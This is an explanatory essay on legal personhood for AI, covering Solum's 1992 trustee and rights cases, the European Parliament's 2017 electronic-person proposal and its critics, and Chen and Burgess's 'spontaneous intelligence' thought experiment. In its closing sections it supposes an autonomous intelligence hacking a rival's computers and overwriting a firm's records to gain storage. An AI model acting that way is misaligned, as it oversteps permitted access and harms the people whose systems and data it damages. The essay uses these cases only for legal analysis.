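# Jiahong Chen and Paul Burgess's 2019 article in the debate over electronic personhood for AI

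## Legal personhood and Solum's 1992 test cases for AI

In *The boundaries of legal personhood*, the legal scholars Jiahong Chen and Paul Burgess (2019) imagined an intelligence that nobody made and used it to test how the law separates humans, AI systems, companies and animals. Lawyers had been debating since the 1980s whether a machine could hold rights and duties. Understanding what their article added requires knowing the earlier steps in that debate, especially a 1992 essay by Lawrence Solum and a 2017 proposal by the European Parliament.

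### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold its own rights and duties, and legal personhood is that status. Human beings are natural persons. Any other legal person, such as a company, a state or a university, is a juridical person. The word "person" can mislead, because a juridical person need not think or feel. A company has the status because it can own a warehouse, lease another and go to court over either.

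The rights and responsibilities that come with legal personhood vary a good deal. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, compares an adult with an infant. The adult can own a house, sell it, sue the buyer and face trial for fraud. The infant can also own the house, and nobody can own the infant, but a guardian has to sell or sue on the infant's behalf, and no court will hold the infant responsible for anything. People move from one position to the other gradually. In Finland, nobody can change a twelve-year-old's religious affiliation without the child's written consent, a fifteen-year-old can change it with the guardians' consent, and an adult can decide alone.

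A company makes contracts and sues through the people who run it, and it can commit crimes. But it cannot marry or be anyone's child, and EU data protection law gives it no rights, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons*. Unlike a human being, it can have owners.

Animals are mostly not treated as legal persons. Cruelty laws protect a dog, yet the dog has an owner, owns nothing and cannot be a party to a contract or a lawsuit. On one traditional definition, a single right is enough to make something a legal person, and a cruelty law arguably gives the dog one. Kurki instead treats personhood as a large bundle of rights and duties, and a thing may hold a few of them without being a person. In 2014 a New York court applied a stricter test, which infants would also fail, when it refused personhood to a chimpanzee on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear duties.

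Giving an AI system legal personhood means deciding which rights and duties it would get, and why. Instrumental reasons appeal to the good that the status does for others. The usual case for company personhood is instrumental because it rests on economic benefits. Inherent reasons, which Kurki calls "intrinsic", appeal to the nature of the entity itself, such as its ability to suffer or reason. The difference matters because the two kinds of reason call for different rights and duties. If the aim is to give accident victims someone to sue, the AI needs money and the capacity to be sued, and it hardly matters whether somebody owns it. If the AI is conscious, the first change may need to be that nobody can own it.

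Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that bar courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising animals, nature, AI or inanimate objects as legal persons. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, expects more such debates as campaigns for nonhuman rights continue.

### Why Solum went to the law

Legal personhood for AI was not a live issue when Solum, an American law professor, wrote *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He acknowledged that no existing program had capacities that would justify a serious judicial inquiry. He was interested in a stalled philosophical debate over the Turing Test and the Chinese Room. In the Turing Test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing thought that a machine able to pass must count as intelligent. In John Searle's Chinese Room, someone who knows no Chinese produces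 fluent Chinese replies by following a rule book. Searle concluded that running a program, however good the output, is not understanding.

Solum asked what difference it would make if a judge had to decide whether an AI could be a legal person. He started from the earlier jurist John Chipman Gray, who defined a legal person as a subject of legal rights and duties and thought the label a fiction unless the thing had "intelligence" and "will". Solum built one test case around each. The first, an AI that serves as a trustee, raises the question of intelligence, meaning the ability to do a complicated job. The second, an AI that claims constitutional rights, raises the question of will, along with consciousness and the rest of mental life.

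### The AI trustee

In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for a beneficiary, on terms set by the settlor, who created the trust. Solum imagines software taking over the trustee's work in stages. At first it places the investments, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return while a human trustee makes the decisions. Then settlors require the human to follow the program's advice, perhaps because trusts do worse when the human overrides it, and one human ends up nominally in charge of thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor who wants to save the human trustee's fee or avoid embezzlement names the program as trustee instead.

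American trust law lets companies and governments serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum gives this point little weight because companies have human directors. He asks instead whether the AI would be competent, and considers two objections.

The responsibility objection is that an AI could neither compensate the trust nor suffer punishment if it failed in its duties. Take the kind of bug that Solum himself mentions, and put invented figures to it. A trust holds $500,000 for two sisters. The program starts buying and selling the same shares over and over, and brokers' fees eat up $60,000 before anyone notices. A human trustee who did this through carelessness would owe the sisters $60,000. The AI has no money of its own. The sisters might have a product liability claim against the manufacturer, and Solum notes that the law already had this route for faulty expert systems.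 But he also suggests that the AI could carry insurance. The insurer would pay the $60,000, and the sisters would be no worse off than with a careful trustee. He thinks the cover might even cost less than a human's. (If the shares had merely fallen in a crash, after a sensible choice of investments, nobody would owe anything, because a trustee answers for want of care and not for bad luck.)

This is a good answer on compensation, but it leaves some problems unresolved. The AI would already have to be a legal person to buy a policy in its own name, a difficulty Solum raises in a footnote about hiring lawyers. He does not explain how a program without assets would pay the premium. A policy in the name of the program's owner would presumably compensate the sisters just as well, without creating a new legal person.

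Insurers also may not cover intentional wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Solum's reply depends on the purpose of punishment. If the purpose is deterrence, the trustee program does not need it because it cannot steal, which seems a reason to prefer it to a human. (He concedes in another footnote that a cleverer AI might break the law on its own initiative, for example by getting inside information from other AIs.) If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public a lesson, it is hard to see what punishing a program would mean. Companies raise much the same problem, yet they are legal persons. Solum concludes only that an AI could be responsible in a way that serves some of the purposes of a trustee's liability, and that the answer is unclear on a wider view of punishment.

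Moussa and Windle (2016), in *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, revisited both of Solum's test cases after the arrival of deep learning. Insurance pays the victim but does nothing to the AI. To fill this gap, they proposed reprogramming an errant system, cutting it off from the network or deleting it. Those measures would stop further damage, but an owner can already do all of this to ordinary software, so they do little to show that the AI itself is being held responsible.

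The judgment objection is that following rules, however many, is not the same as exercising discretion. Solum works through three situations:

- **Changed circumstances.** A settlor orders investment in Imperial Russian bonds, and then comes the revolution. A human trustee can see that the instruction has lost its point. A program might go on buying at what look like bargain prices. Careful drafting helps, and so does a clause that hands over to a human, but the program still has to notice that something has changed.
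- **Fairness.** One beneficiary receives the income for life and another gets the capital afterwards. The first has a sudden need for money that can only come at the second's expense, and the trustee owes both of them impartiality.
- **Lawsuits.** Somebody has to decide whether to settle, and whether the trust's own lawyers are running up the bill. Solum warns against romanticising human trustees here, since they often decide badly.

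For each of these problems, Solum finds a workaround that would let a fairly limited program run a simple trust. But the law of trusts, as he read it, had no category of limited trustee, so anyone allowed to run a simple trust could also run the most complex one. An AI would therefore have to be good enough for general service, able to handle novelty, fairness and litigation. He thought an AI that passed the Turing Test would be more than good enough, and one that fell somewhat short might be good enough too.

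Solum sees lower costs and less theft as reasons for the law to create a limited category for AI, but not if the AI leaves the trust without help whenever somebody sues. He rejects the objection that the human standing by would be the "real" trustee. If a friend agrees to run a family trust on the understanding that a lawyer will step in if trouble arises, and none does, nobody would say that the lawyer had been the trustee all along.

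Solum's position in this first case is therefore conditional but fairly firm. He thinks a court should ask whether the AI can do the job, and that both the Chinese Room argument and the question of whether the AI has an inner life are irrelevant.

### The AI that claims constitutional rights

The other case is set further in the future. In it, AIs drive cars, manage factories and write best-selling romance novels, and people deal with them daily as independent, intelligent beings. One AI claims that the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone from owning it. A lawyer sues its owner on its behalf.

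Solum asks whether an AI should have rights for its own sake. He sets aside instrumental reasons, though he thinks it would be easy enough to defend free speech for AIs because humans would gain useful information. He then considers three kinds of objection.

One objection to AI personhood is that AIs are not human. The Fourteenth Amendment refers to persons "born or naturalized", but companies enjoy some of its protections, so the text does not settle the matter. The comparison with companies gives AI personhood little support, however, because their rights may only stand in for those of shareholders. The concept of a person may also be tied to human life. Solum replies that the concept could change in a world full of capable AIs, and that nobody can rule this out in advance by analysing it.

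A blunter version of the argument is that humans should refuse rights to AIs, whatever their qualities, because granting them is not in the human interest. Solum finds this akin to a slave owner's reasoning, but admits that his intuition does not answer the argument, which assumes that morality extends only to humans. He responds to the fear that AIs with rights might take over by saying that if AIs are dangerous, they should not be built, though this remedy works only if nobody has built them yet.

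One objection to legal personhood for AIs is that they lack something it requires, such as a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something), feelings, interests or free will. Solum rejects the arguments about souls and interests on political grounds. He argues that in a society whose members disagree deeply about religion and the good life, a court should not decide a case on one contested view of either.

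Solum takes consciousness more seriously, because rights of this kind presuppose a holder whose life can go well or badly from its own point of view. He does not claim that an AI could be conscious. He accepts that there is a presumption against it, since so far as anyone knows only brains have ever produced consciousness, but he thinks evidence could overturn that presumption. In his imagined trial, the AI testifies that it is aware, the owner's lawyer argues that it is a zombie that only behaves as if it were conscious, and the AI's lawyer replies that the same doubt applies to one's neighbour. A jury might decide either way, probably based on its members' everyday experience with AIs.

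Solum treats intentionality and feelings the same way. On free will, he argues that human actions also have causes. An action is free when it comes about through conscious reasoning and deliberation, and an AI's actions might come about this way too. An AI controlled by a device with a button marked "Obey" would have lost its freedom, but so would a human with a similar implant, so the device would not prove that AIs cannot be free.

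A remaining objection is that a simulated mind may not be a real mind, just as a simulated earthquake does not shake the ground. Solum answers that an AI, unlike a simulated earthquake, acts in the world and can take a human's place in it. He grants, though, that behaviour is not conclusive. A well-confirmed science of the brain might one day show that a convincing AI had only the outward signs of consciousness, and he thinks that finding would probably decide the case against the AI.

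**AIs ought to be property.** This objection draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what they make by their labour. People make AIs, so people should own them. The same argument would seem to make children the property of their parents, which Locke avoided by saying that God gives children life. Solum thinks this answer is unnecessary, since hardly anyone believes that parents would own their children even if they had literally made them, and a human whom scientists assembled from raw chemicals would not be a slave either. The objection therefore adds nothing, in his view, because AIs that qualify as persons should not be property even though people made them. Chen and Burgess's "spontaneous intelligence" has no maker who could claim to own it.

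### What Solum left undecided

Later summaries tend to present Solum as more hostile to AI rights than he was. Moussa and Windle conclude by describing his essay as an explanation of why AIs should not have constitutional rights, but the grounds they list are the objections he set out to answer. Novelli and colleagues say he concluded that the lack of humanlike intentionality remains a significant barrier, but he predicted that this lack would make little difference once people found it useful to treat AIs as having beliefs and intentions.

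Solum did not endorse rights for AIs either. He went no further than saying that there would be very good reason to treat AIs as persons if they behaved in the right way and science showed that their underlying processes were relatively similar to those of the human mind. He offered no theory of personhood and doubted that anyone had one, either for AIs or for the disputed cases of foetuses, patients in a permanent vegetative state and the higher mammals. He thought an answer would have to wait until life with AIs made the question urgent.

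Solum's trustee is a capable machine whose failures need covering, but he never asks whether the people who build and sell such machines might welcome a new legal person to take the blame instead. This possibility became a central complaint after the European Parliament floated the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017. According to Novelli and colleagues, citations of Solum's essay had been steady until about then and rose sharply from 2018.

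## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal and the case against it

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a non-binding resolution on how civil law should treat robots. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so it asked the European Commission, which can, to propose a directive and to examine a list of possible legal solutions. Nearly all of the later argument concerns the last item on that list, paragraph 59(f), where the Parliament suggested "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run". Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

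Under the other, more ordinary items, makers or owners of certain robots would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, and a compensation fund would pay when no policy covered the damage. Anyone who paid into the fund might get limited liability in return. A public register would show which fund covered which robot. Members added that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". They also wanted the definition of a "smart robot" to require at least a minor physical body, which would have excluded pure software such as Solum's trustee.

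### The gap that members saw

The proposal responded to worry about a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous system does harm and the victim cannot readily hold any human or company responsible. Suppose a grocery robot learns, over weeks of deliveries, that cutting across a cycle path saves time, and one evening it hits a cyclist. The grocer who owns it only typed in an address. The manufacturer tested it properly, and none of its engineers wrote an instruction to cross the path. If liability depends on carelessness, there may be nobody to hold liable.

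Members made this argument in general terms in the recitals, which open the resolution and give the reasons for it. They wrote that existing rules worked where someone could trace the robot's act to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but that a robot that learns from its own experience might behave in ways no human could foresee. They also thought the EU's 1985 directive on defective products would not be enough, because the victim has to prove a defect, and a robot may learn to act in harmful ways long after it leaves the factory.

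The gap may be narrower than this suggests. Members themselves noted that makers, owners and users could be strictly liable, that is, liable without fault. The cyclist would then have to show only that the robot's harmful behaviour caused her injury, and the grocer would pay whether or not he was careless. The gap therefore arises where the law requires fault, and a legislature can close much of it by dropping that requirement. Kate Darling, a researcher in robot ethics, similarly told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, but nobody holds it legally responsible.

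Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, objects that the case for electronic personhood confuses autonomy with unpredictability. Even a machine under direct human control can surprise its operator. And people can predict some of the risks of using a robot, such as a surgical robot, without being able to predict everything it will do. The grocer's supplier could surely have foreseen the risk of collisions, even if it did not foresee this one.

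### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's reply

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published a detailed reply, *Of, for, and by the people*, later in 2017. They first concede that the law could make a robot a legal person. In their account, legal personhood is a fiction. A legal system chooses what to treat as a person, and the thing's nature does not determine the choice.

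Bryson, Diamantis and Grant give the example of the Bank for International Settlements, which a group of states created by treaty in 1930. It was both a company with shares and a person in international law. Some of the founders doubted that this was legally possible and added a complicated arrangement under Swiss law, but an arbitral tribunal later accepted the bank's status because the states had plainly intended it. Lawmakers could likewise make a robot a legal person. Bryson and her colleagues therefore ask whether doing so would serve the purposes of the legal system, which they take to be advancing the material interests of existing legal persons and enforcing weighty moral rights, with preference for humans when equally weighty rights conflict.

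Personhood is also divisible, since adults, infants and companies have different rights. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody would own it. American companies have most constitutional rights, but not the right against self-incrimination. When the International Court of Justice advised in the 1940s that the United Nations could bring claims against states, it added that this did not make the UN a state. "Electronic person" therefore means little until lawmakers list the rights and duties that come with it. The Parliament's proposal included a duty to make good any damage and possibly covered dealings with third parties, but left the rest open.

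Even a full list might not be enough, because a right that exists in law may be impossible to use in practice. Ecuador's constitution gave nature a right to respect, but nature cannot go to court. The right has had some effect because the constitution also lets anyone in the country sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens sued and stopped a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed.

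Duties also need procedures for enforcing them. More than half a century passed between the advice that the UN could sue and confirmation that it could be responsible for its own breaches, and the three authors found that there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation. If robots became legal persons, courts would have to work out who could sue on a robot's behalf, who could sue it, and how existing rules applied to it.

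Their best-known complaint is that an electronic person could serve as a liability shield, letting the people behind it avoid paying for harm they caused. They cite the International Tin Council as a warning. A group of states had set up the council and used it to try to corner the world tin market. It ran up debts that it could not pay when the price of tin collapsed, so its creditors turned to the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule in English or international law that would let it make the states pay.

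Courts can sometimes look behind a legal person to the people it serves, which lawyers call piercing the veil. A tribunal did something similar in a 1926 arbitration between Britain and the United States. The Cayuga, an indigenous nation, had corporate status in New York but none in international law, so the tribunal dealt with its individual members. But the treaty expressly provided for the arbitrators to apply principles of fairness. Even where the law allows judges to pierce the veil, they tend to do so cautiously and only in exceptional cases. A company in a risky business would therefore have good reason to use a robot with legal personhood, so that the robot would be liable for harm to the public instead of the company.

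Piercing the veil would not help if no human was directing the robot, which might be the case once an advanced robot had started work. The robot would also need money and someone to represent it in court. Once the money had gone, the law would have few other remedies against it, whereas an insolvent human can still apologise or go to jail.

Suppose that the cyclist's injuries cost her €600,000, that the grocery robot is an electronic person, and that its manufacturer had to put €100,000 into an account in the robot's name. Earlier accidents have already used up €70,000 of that, so when the cyclist wins her case, she collects €30,000. The robot still owes her €570,000, since members of the Parliament insisted that the law should not limit compensation for personal injury merely because a machine caused it. But she has no way to collect this debt. If the grocer runs fifty such robots, each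 a separate person with its own account, the other forty-nine accounts may hold as much as €4.9 million, but she cannot claim any of it.

How bad this is depends on whether the robot's liability would replace that of the grocer and the manufacturer or be added to it, which paragraph 59(f) leaves open. If it is added, and the grocer is strictly liable, the cyclist takes €30,000 from the robot and claims the rest from the grocer, so the new legal person shields nobody from liability.

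The Tin Council's creditors lost because no rule made its member states answerable, and a legislature that creates electronic persons could write such a rule. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that very careful planning might make robots accountable, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that purely synthetic entities should never become persons, "either in law or fact". Their cases show that new legal persons cause trouble when lawmakers leave important questions unanswered. That is a good reason to distrust one vague sentence in a resolution, but it is weaker evidence that no version of electronic personhood could work.

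The argument so far concerns instrumental reasons. The three authors accept that if robots had moral rights, the law would have a reason to recognise them. But they argue that the robots of 2017 passed no plausible test for moral rights, and that people can choose not to build robots that would. Governments could ban such machines, as they might ban human cloning, or keep them out of commercial products. Even a robot with moral rights would not automatically qualify for legal personhood, because lawmakers would first have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing persons.

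The advice not to build such robots does not help a machine with moral rights that somebody has already built, or Chen and Burgess's spontaneous intelligence, which nobody chose to make.

### Could a limited status help victims?

Supporters' best reply is that a limited, funded legal status could help people harmed by robots. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, considers a version called partial legal capacity, an idea from German civil law that would make an AI system a legal person for some purposes but not others. In theory, the status could consist of duties alone.

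Mocanu also reports an argument that personhood would strengthen liability, because the victim would deal with one defendant instead of a long chain of companies around the world. This could help the cyclist if the sensors, software and maps came from three firms that each blamed the other two, because she could claim against the robot without having to establish which firm was at fault. If the robot had a €1 million insurance policy in its name, she would collect the full €600,000.

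Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, thinks that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant conflated two questions, because something can make binding deals, and have money set aside to cover them, without being a legal person. In ancient Rome, enslaved people were legally things, yet they played a crucial part in commerce. A master could grant a slave a *peculium*, a sum of money or property to trade with. Pagallo sees this as a way to keep the slave's decisions from ruining the master while giving the other party something to claim against. He adds that the European Union operated for almost two decades without legal personality.

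Pagallo calls full personhood for current robots nonsense. But he treats it as an empirical question whether registers, insurance or a modern *peculium* could make AI systems answerable in business. Governments could investigate this in places like Japan's special zones for testing robots.

The distinction is useful, but it also removes much of the case for electronic persons. As with Solum's trustee, an insurance policy in the owner's name would work just as well. If the grocer were strictly liable and had to carry the same €1 million of cover, the cyclist would have a single defendant and would receive the whole €600,000. A *peculium* can run out of money, just as an electronic person's account can. Mocanu describes a similar objection in the EU's later thinking, that liability is of little use unless the liable party has assets, and that giving assets to AI systems would require more legal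 rules. Electronic personhood might still help where a victim can find no owner, operator or maker to sue, but the compensation fund in the same 2017 list could cover those cases too.

### The open letter of April 2018

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer and a member of the ethics committee of France's national research centre, feared that the Commission would take up the Parliament's idea. In her appeal for signatures, which appears in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she says she wrote the letter "to fight against this drift". TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and counts 156 experts among the signatories. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

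Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that the signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought science fiction and sensational press announcements had led members of the Parliament to overestimate even the most advanced robots. They also argued that neither of the two familiar kinds of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with the status of a human being would acquire rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. A robot with the status of a company would need humans to direct and represent it, and the signatories said that a robot has none.

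The point about exaggerated abilities was fair in 2018, though AI systems have since become far more capable. The legal argument is weaker. If personhood is divisible, lawmakers need not copy either model, and they can require a robot to pay for damage without giving it a right to citizenship. Many robots also have people behind them, such as the grocer behind a grocery robot, and critics fear that these people would use a robot's personhood to shield themselves from liability. James Hughes, a sociologist who agreed that current robots should not have rights, told Gizmodo that it was circular to say that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights.

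A scholar at Utrecht University who signed the letter gave more modest reasons on the RENFORCE Blog, arguing that the Parliament should have studied robotics much more thoroughly and then drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously. At a seminar in Utrecht, the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries had also questioned whether the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality.

The Commission published its plans on 25 April 2018. Pagallo notes that the Commission did not mention electronic personhood in them, and instead promised ethical guidelines and guidance on how the product liability directive applies to new technology. The letter may have had some influence, but the Commission was already working on the plans before the letter appeared.

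### What EU law does instead

The Parliament itself dropped the idea in its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, in which members wrote that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". They reasoned that the harm such systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody can trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Members passed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

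Members proposed to concentrate on the operator, meaning whoever has some control over the risk of running the system, much like the owner of a car. Operators included the business that uses and benefits from the system, as well as any company that keeps supplying its data and technical support. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. For other systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken proper care. If there were several operators, the victim could claim the full amount from any one of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. Under these rules, the cyclist could have sued the grocer without first finding out whose software had failed.

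This resolution was not binding either. Electronic personhood has not returned to EU legislation, but Mocanu considers it premature to say that the EU has abandoned the idea for good, since the 2017 text proposed it only for "the long run". She also criticises the 2020 scheme for softening liability for systems that are not high-risk, although harm from them may be just as hard to trace.

Current EU law treats an AI system as a product and assigns responsibility for it to a company or person. A 2024 directive replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. Its recitals, as published by Lexaris, state that software counts as a product and that AI developers should count as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the 1985 rules still apply to products that reached the market before that date, as Pinsent Masons explain. The EU's AI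 Act, a separate law on AI safety and transparency, puts its duties on the people and companies that supply or use AI systems. Authorities began enforcing the act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

These rules still leave some victims without an easy claim. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the new directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for injury to people but not for lost money. The directive could help the cyclist if she can show that the robot was defective, but it would not help beneficiaries whose AI trustee had wasted their savings. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it.

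Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the argument over who should pay. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members were split in October 2026 over whether to bring the liability rules back. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would excuse for being innovative.

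## What Chen and Burgess argued in 2019

Jiahong Chen is a senior lecturer in law who works mainly on data protection, cybersecurity and AI, according to the University of Sheffield's page *Dr Jiahong Chen*. Paul Burgess is a senior lecturer at Monash University in Australia who studies the use of AI in large-scale public decisions, according to Singapore Management University's profile *Paul Burgess*. Both earned their doctorates at Edinburgh.

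Chen and Burgess's article appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, which had published Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's paper two years earlier. It uses the term "spontaneous intelligence", or SI, for intelligence that nobody made. Novelli and colleagues place the article among thought experiments that challenge and expand the boundaries of legal personhood.

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, reported several of the article's points, with page references, in a lecture in November 2019. The description of Chen and Burgess's reasoning below relies only on his account. The points he reported concern robots and software, so the application to SI, the comparisons with earlier works and the worked example are not taken from the article.

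### What a robot shares with a company

One approach to AI personhood would give sophisticated AI systems with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, a status like a company's. Sales (2019), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, cites Chen and Burgess for three similarities between such systems and companies: both have a physical location, humans create both for a purpose or function, and there are policy reasons in both cases for tracing liability back to other people or companies.

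Chen and Burgess also argue that AI systems differ too much for a single approach to suit them all. They distinguish the ordinary software in household appliances, for which product liability is enough, from the software in complex AI products. A washing machine that floods a kitchen because of a bug raises no question of personhood, though a self-driving car might.

The same three factors can be applied to SI and the other entities in the article's title. A wild animal is worth including as well as a dog, because the wild animal has no owner.

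| | Location | Made by people for a purpose | Someone else to hold liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Registered office | Yes | Sometimes its directors or owners |
| Self-driving car | Wherever the car is | Yes | Maker, owner or operator |
| Adult human | Wherever the body is | No | Rarely, though an employer may be |
| Dog | Wherever the body is | Often bred for one | Owner or keeper |
| Wild deer | Wherever the body is | No | Usually nobody |
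| SI spread over many computers | No single place | No | Nobody, at least at first |

SI has none of the three features that make the company a plausible model for a robot. On these factors it most resembles a deer. When a deer runs into a car, the driver pays for the repair or claims on insurance, and nobody thinks the deer should be a legal person so that the driver can sue it. But a deer cannot hold money, make a bargain or understand a court order, and SI might be able to do all three. In those respects it is closer to an adult human, who also has no maker with a purpose in mind and who answers for their own acts.

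Location is probably the least important of the factors. A company has an address because the law requires it to register one, and a legislature could assign SI an address in the same way, but could not give it a maker.

### Why the missing maker matters

When a machine causes harm, courts usually look for the people behind it. Sales describes a 2019 case in Singapore in which two trading programs dealt with each other and, after a glitch, one bought currency at about 1/250th of its true value. The platform tried to undo the trades, partly on the ground of mistake, but lost. Mistake requires someone who was mistaken, so the judge considered what the programmers had in mind, although they had taken no part in the trades. Sales expects that looking to a program's creators in this way may one day seem unreal. It would be impossible if one of the traders were a spontaneous intelligence (SI),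 because an SI would have no programmer.

The lack of a maker can count for or against personhood, depending on the theory. If robots are to be treated like companies because liability can be traced back to others, SI is a poor candidate. But Sales also reports a middle position from the legal scholar Robert van den Hoven van Genderen. He would give legal personality to some AI systems, depending on how autonomously they work and whether society needs it, and deny it where responsibility can be traced to an existing legal person. On that test, SI is a better candidate than any robot on the market.

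On rights, SI changes Solum's 1992 analysis less than it may seem. Solum's AI trustee has a settlor who appoints it, and his AI claimant has an owner to sue. SI has neither, but somebody might still claim to own it. The law has traditionally let people acquire wild animals by catching them, and a company that confined SI to its own servers could argue for the same rule. SI would then need a reason why nobody may own it, such as consciousness. The dispute would be the same as in Solum's second case, except that SI would face a captor instead of a maker.

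### Whether the liability shield still applies

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, shares Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's worry that people could hide behind an AI system with legal personality. This worry applies only if somebody stands behind the machine, which is not the case when spontaneous intelligence (SI) comes into being, so making SI a legal person at that point would shield nobody.

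This could change quickly. Suppose a shipping company starts paying SI to plan its routes, and SI breaks into a rival's computers to find out its prices. The company now profits from what SI does and has a strong incentive to blame SI alone. Under vicarious liability, courts already hold employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, and Sales notes that the law could combine this rule with personhood for AI. A legislature would have to extend the existing rule to SI.

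False claims would be harder to deal with, because a company whose own AI system had caused the damage could say that the system was SI or that SI had taken it over. The easier it is to establish in law that an intelligence has no maker, the more useful this excuse becomes. A sensible rule would presume that whoever ran the system or profited from it is responsible unless they prove otherwise. The objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, since a careless definition of SI could shield the people responsible, even though personhood for SI would not do so by itself.

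The other main objection in *Of, For, and By the People*, that electronic persons would be hard to hold accountable, applies more strongly to SI than to robots. The law can order a robot's manufacturer to put money in its account, but SI has only the money it earns, and nobody can be sure of finding it, let alone switching it off.

### Who would pay for insurance

The compulsory insurance and the register on the European Parliament's 2017 list would not work for spontaneous intelligence (SI), which has no maker to insure it and no owner to register it. Sales quotes a suggestion by another judge, Lord Hodge, that the law could register a machine as a legal person and require "it or its owner" to carry insurance. SI could perhaps buy its own policy if it had an income, but an insurer would want to know what it was insuring, and no authority could easily penalise SI for being uninsured.

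The compensation fund on the same list is more promising if the money comes from somewhere else. Many countries pay victims of hit-and-run drivers from a levy on motor insurance, so careful drivers cover losses caused by drivers who can't be found. A levy on internet businesses could compensate victims of SI in the same way.

Such a levy would compensate victims without making SI any safer. A manufacturer that pays for insurance has a reason to build safer machines, because a bad safety record raises its premiums. A business that pays a flat levy has no such incentive, because it has no influence over SI. Lower rates for businesses with good security might encourage them to protect their own systems, but the levy would then look much like ordinary insurance against hacking, which a business can buy without any new law.

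### A claim for damaged records

Suppose SI has emerged on the internet and runs on thousands of computers in dozens of countries. It overwrites a Utah freight company's records to get more storage space, and restoring them costs $400,000. The company kept the records on rented servers in Virginia. SI has $90,000 from translation work in an account that it opened under an invented name at a New York exchange.

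SI is the obvious party to sue, but it is not a legal person, and the Utah statute that Liebman describes would stop the court from treating it as one. A lawyer might argue that SI is not artificial because nobody made it. That argument would probably fail, since the statute also covers nature and inanimate objects, but it shows how awkwardly SI fits the usual categories.

A court in a state without such a statute would probably refuse too, because SI meets none of three conditions that American courts have looked for when deciding whether to treat an artificial entity as a person. According to Novelli and colleagues' summary of a study of American case law by the legal scholar Nadia Banteka, courts relied most often on a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). The second condition is circular, since an entity normally gets that right by being a legal person.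 Courts also asked whether the entity was a group of individuals, as a company is.

The freight company may do better to sue the business that rented out the servers. If that business had ignored a known security flaw, the freight company could sue it for carelessness or breach of contract, and SI would matter only as a storm matters in a claim against a bad roofer. If the business had taken proper care, the freight company would have no one to sue.

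**Where to sue.** The lack of a home jurisdiction is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because courts can sometimes hear a claim against an outsider when the damage happened on their territory. Here, the company's loss was in Utah and the servers were in Virginia. The practical difficulties are delivering the court papers and enforcing an order against something that can move its work to another country in seconds.

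If a legislature had made SI a legal person, the freight company could win a $400,000 judgment against it and ask a court to order the exchange to hand over SI's $90,000, which would leave $310,000 unpaid. If SI had kept the money in a digital wallet that only it had the key to, there would be no exchange to order, and the company might collect nothing.

The freight company could collect the same $90,000 even if SI were not a person. Shipping law in England and the United States lets a creditor claim against a ship itself and have a court sell it, even if the owner never appears. A legislature could allow a similar claim against money that SI controls, and a levy of $31 on each of 10,000 businesses would cover the rest. The instrumental reasons for making SI a person are therefore weak, at least for this victim. Personhood would matter more to someone who wanted to hire SI under a binding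 contract, or to SI itself if it had interests worth protecting.

### Whether SI can teach anything about built AI

The obvious objection to all this is that no one has ever encountered SI. Every AI system in use has developers, and somebody runs the computers it works on. The hard legal questions about these systems concern how to divide responsibility among several businesses, and the example of SI cannot help answer them because it involves no businesses. It might even do harm by encouraging people to think of AI as something that arises by itself, when companies build and sell it.

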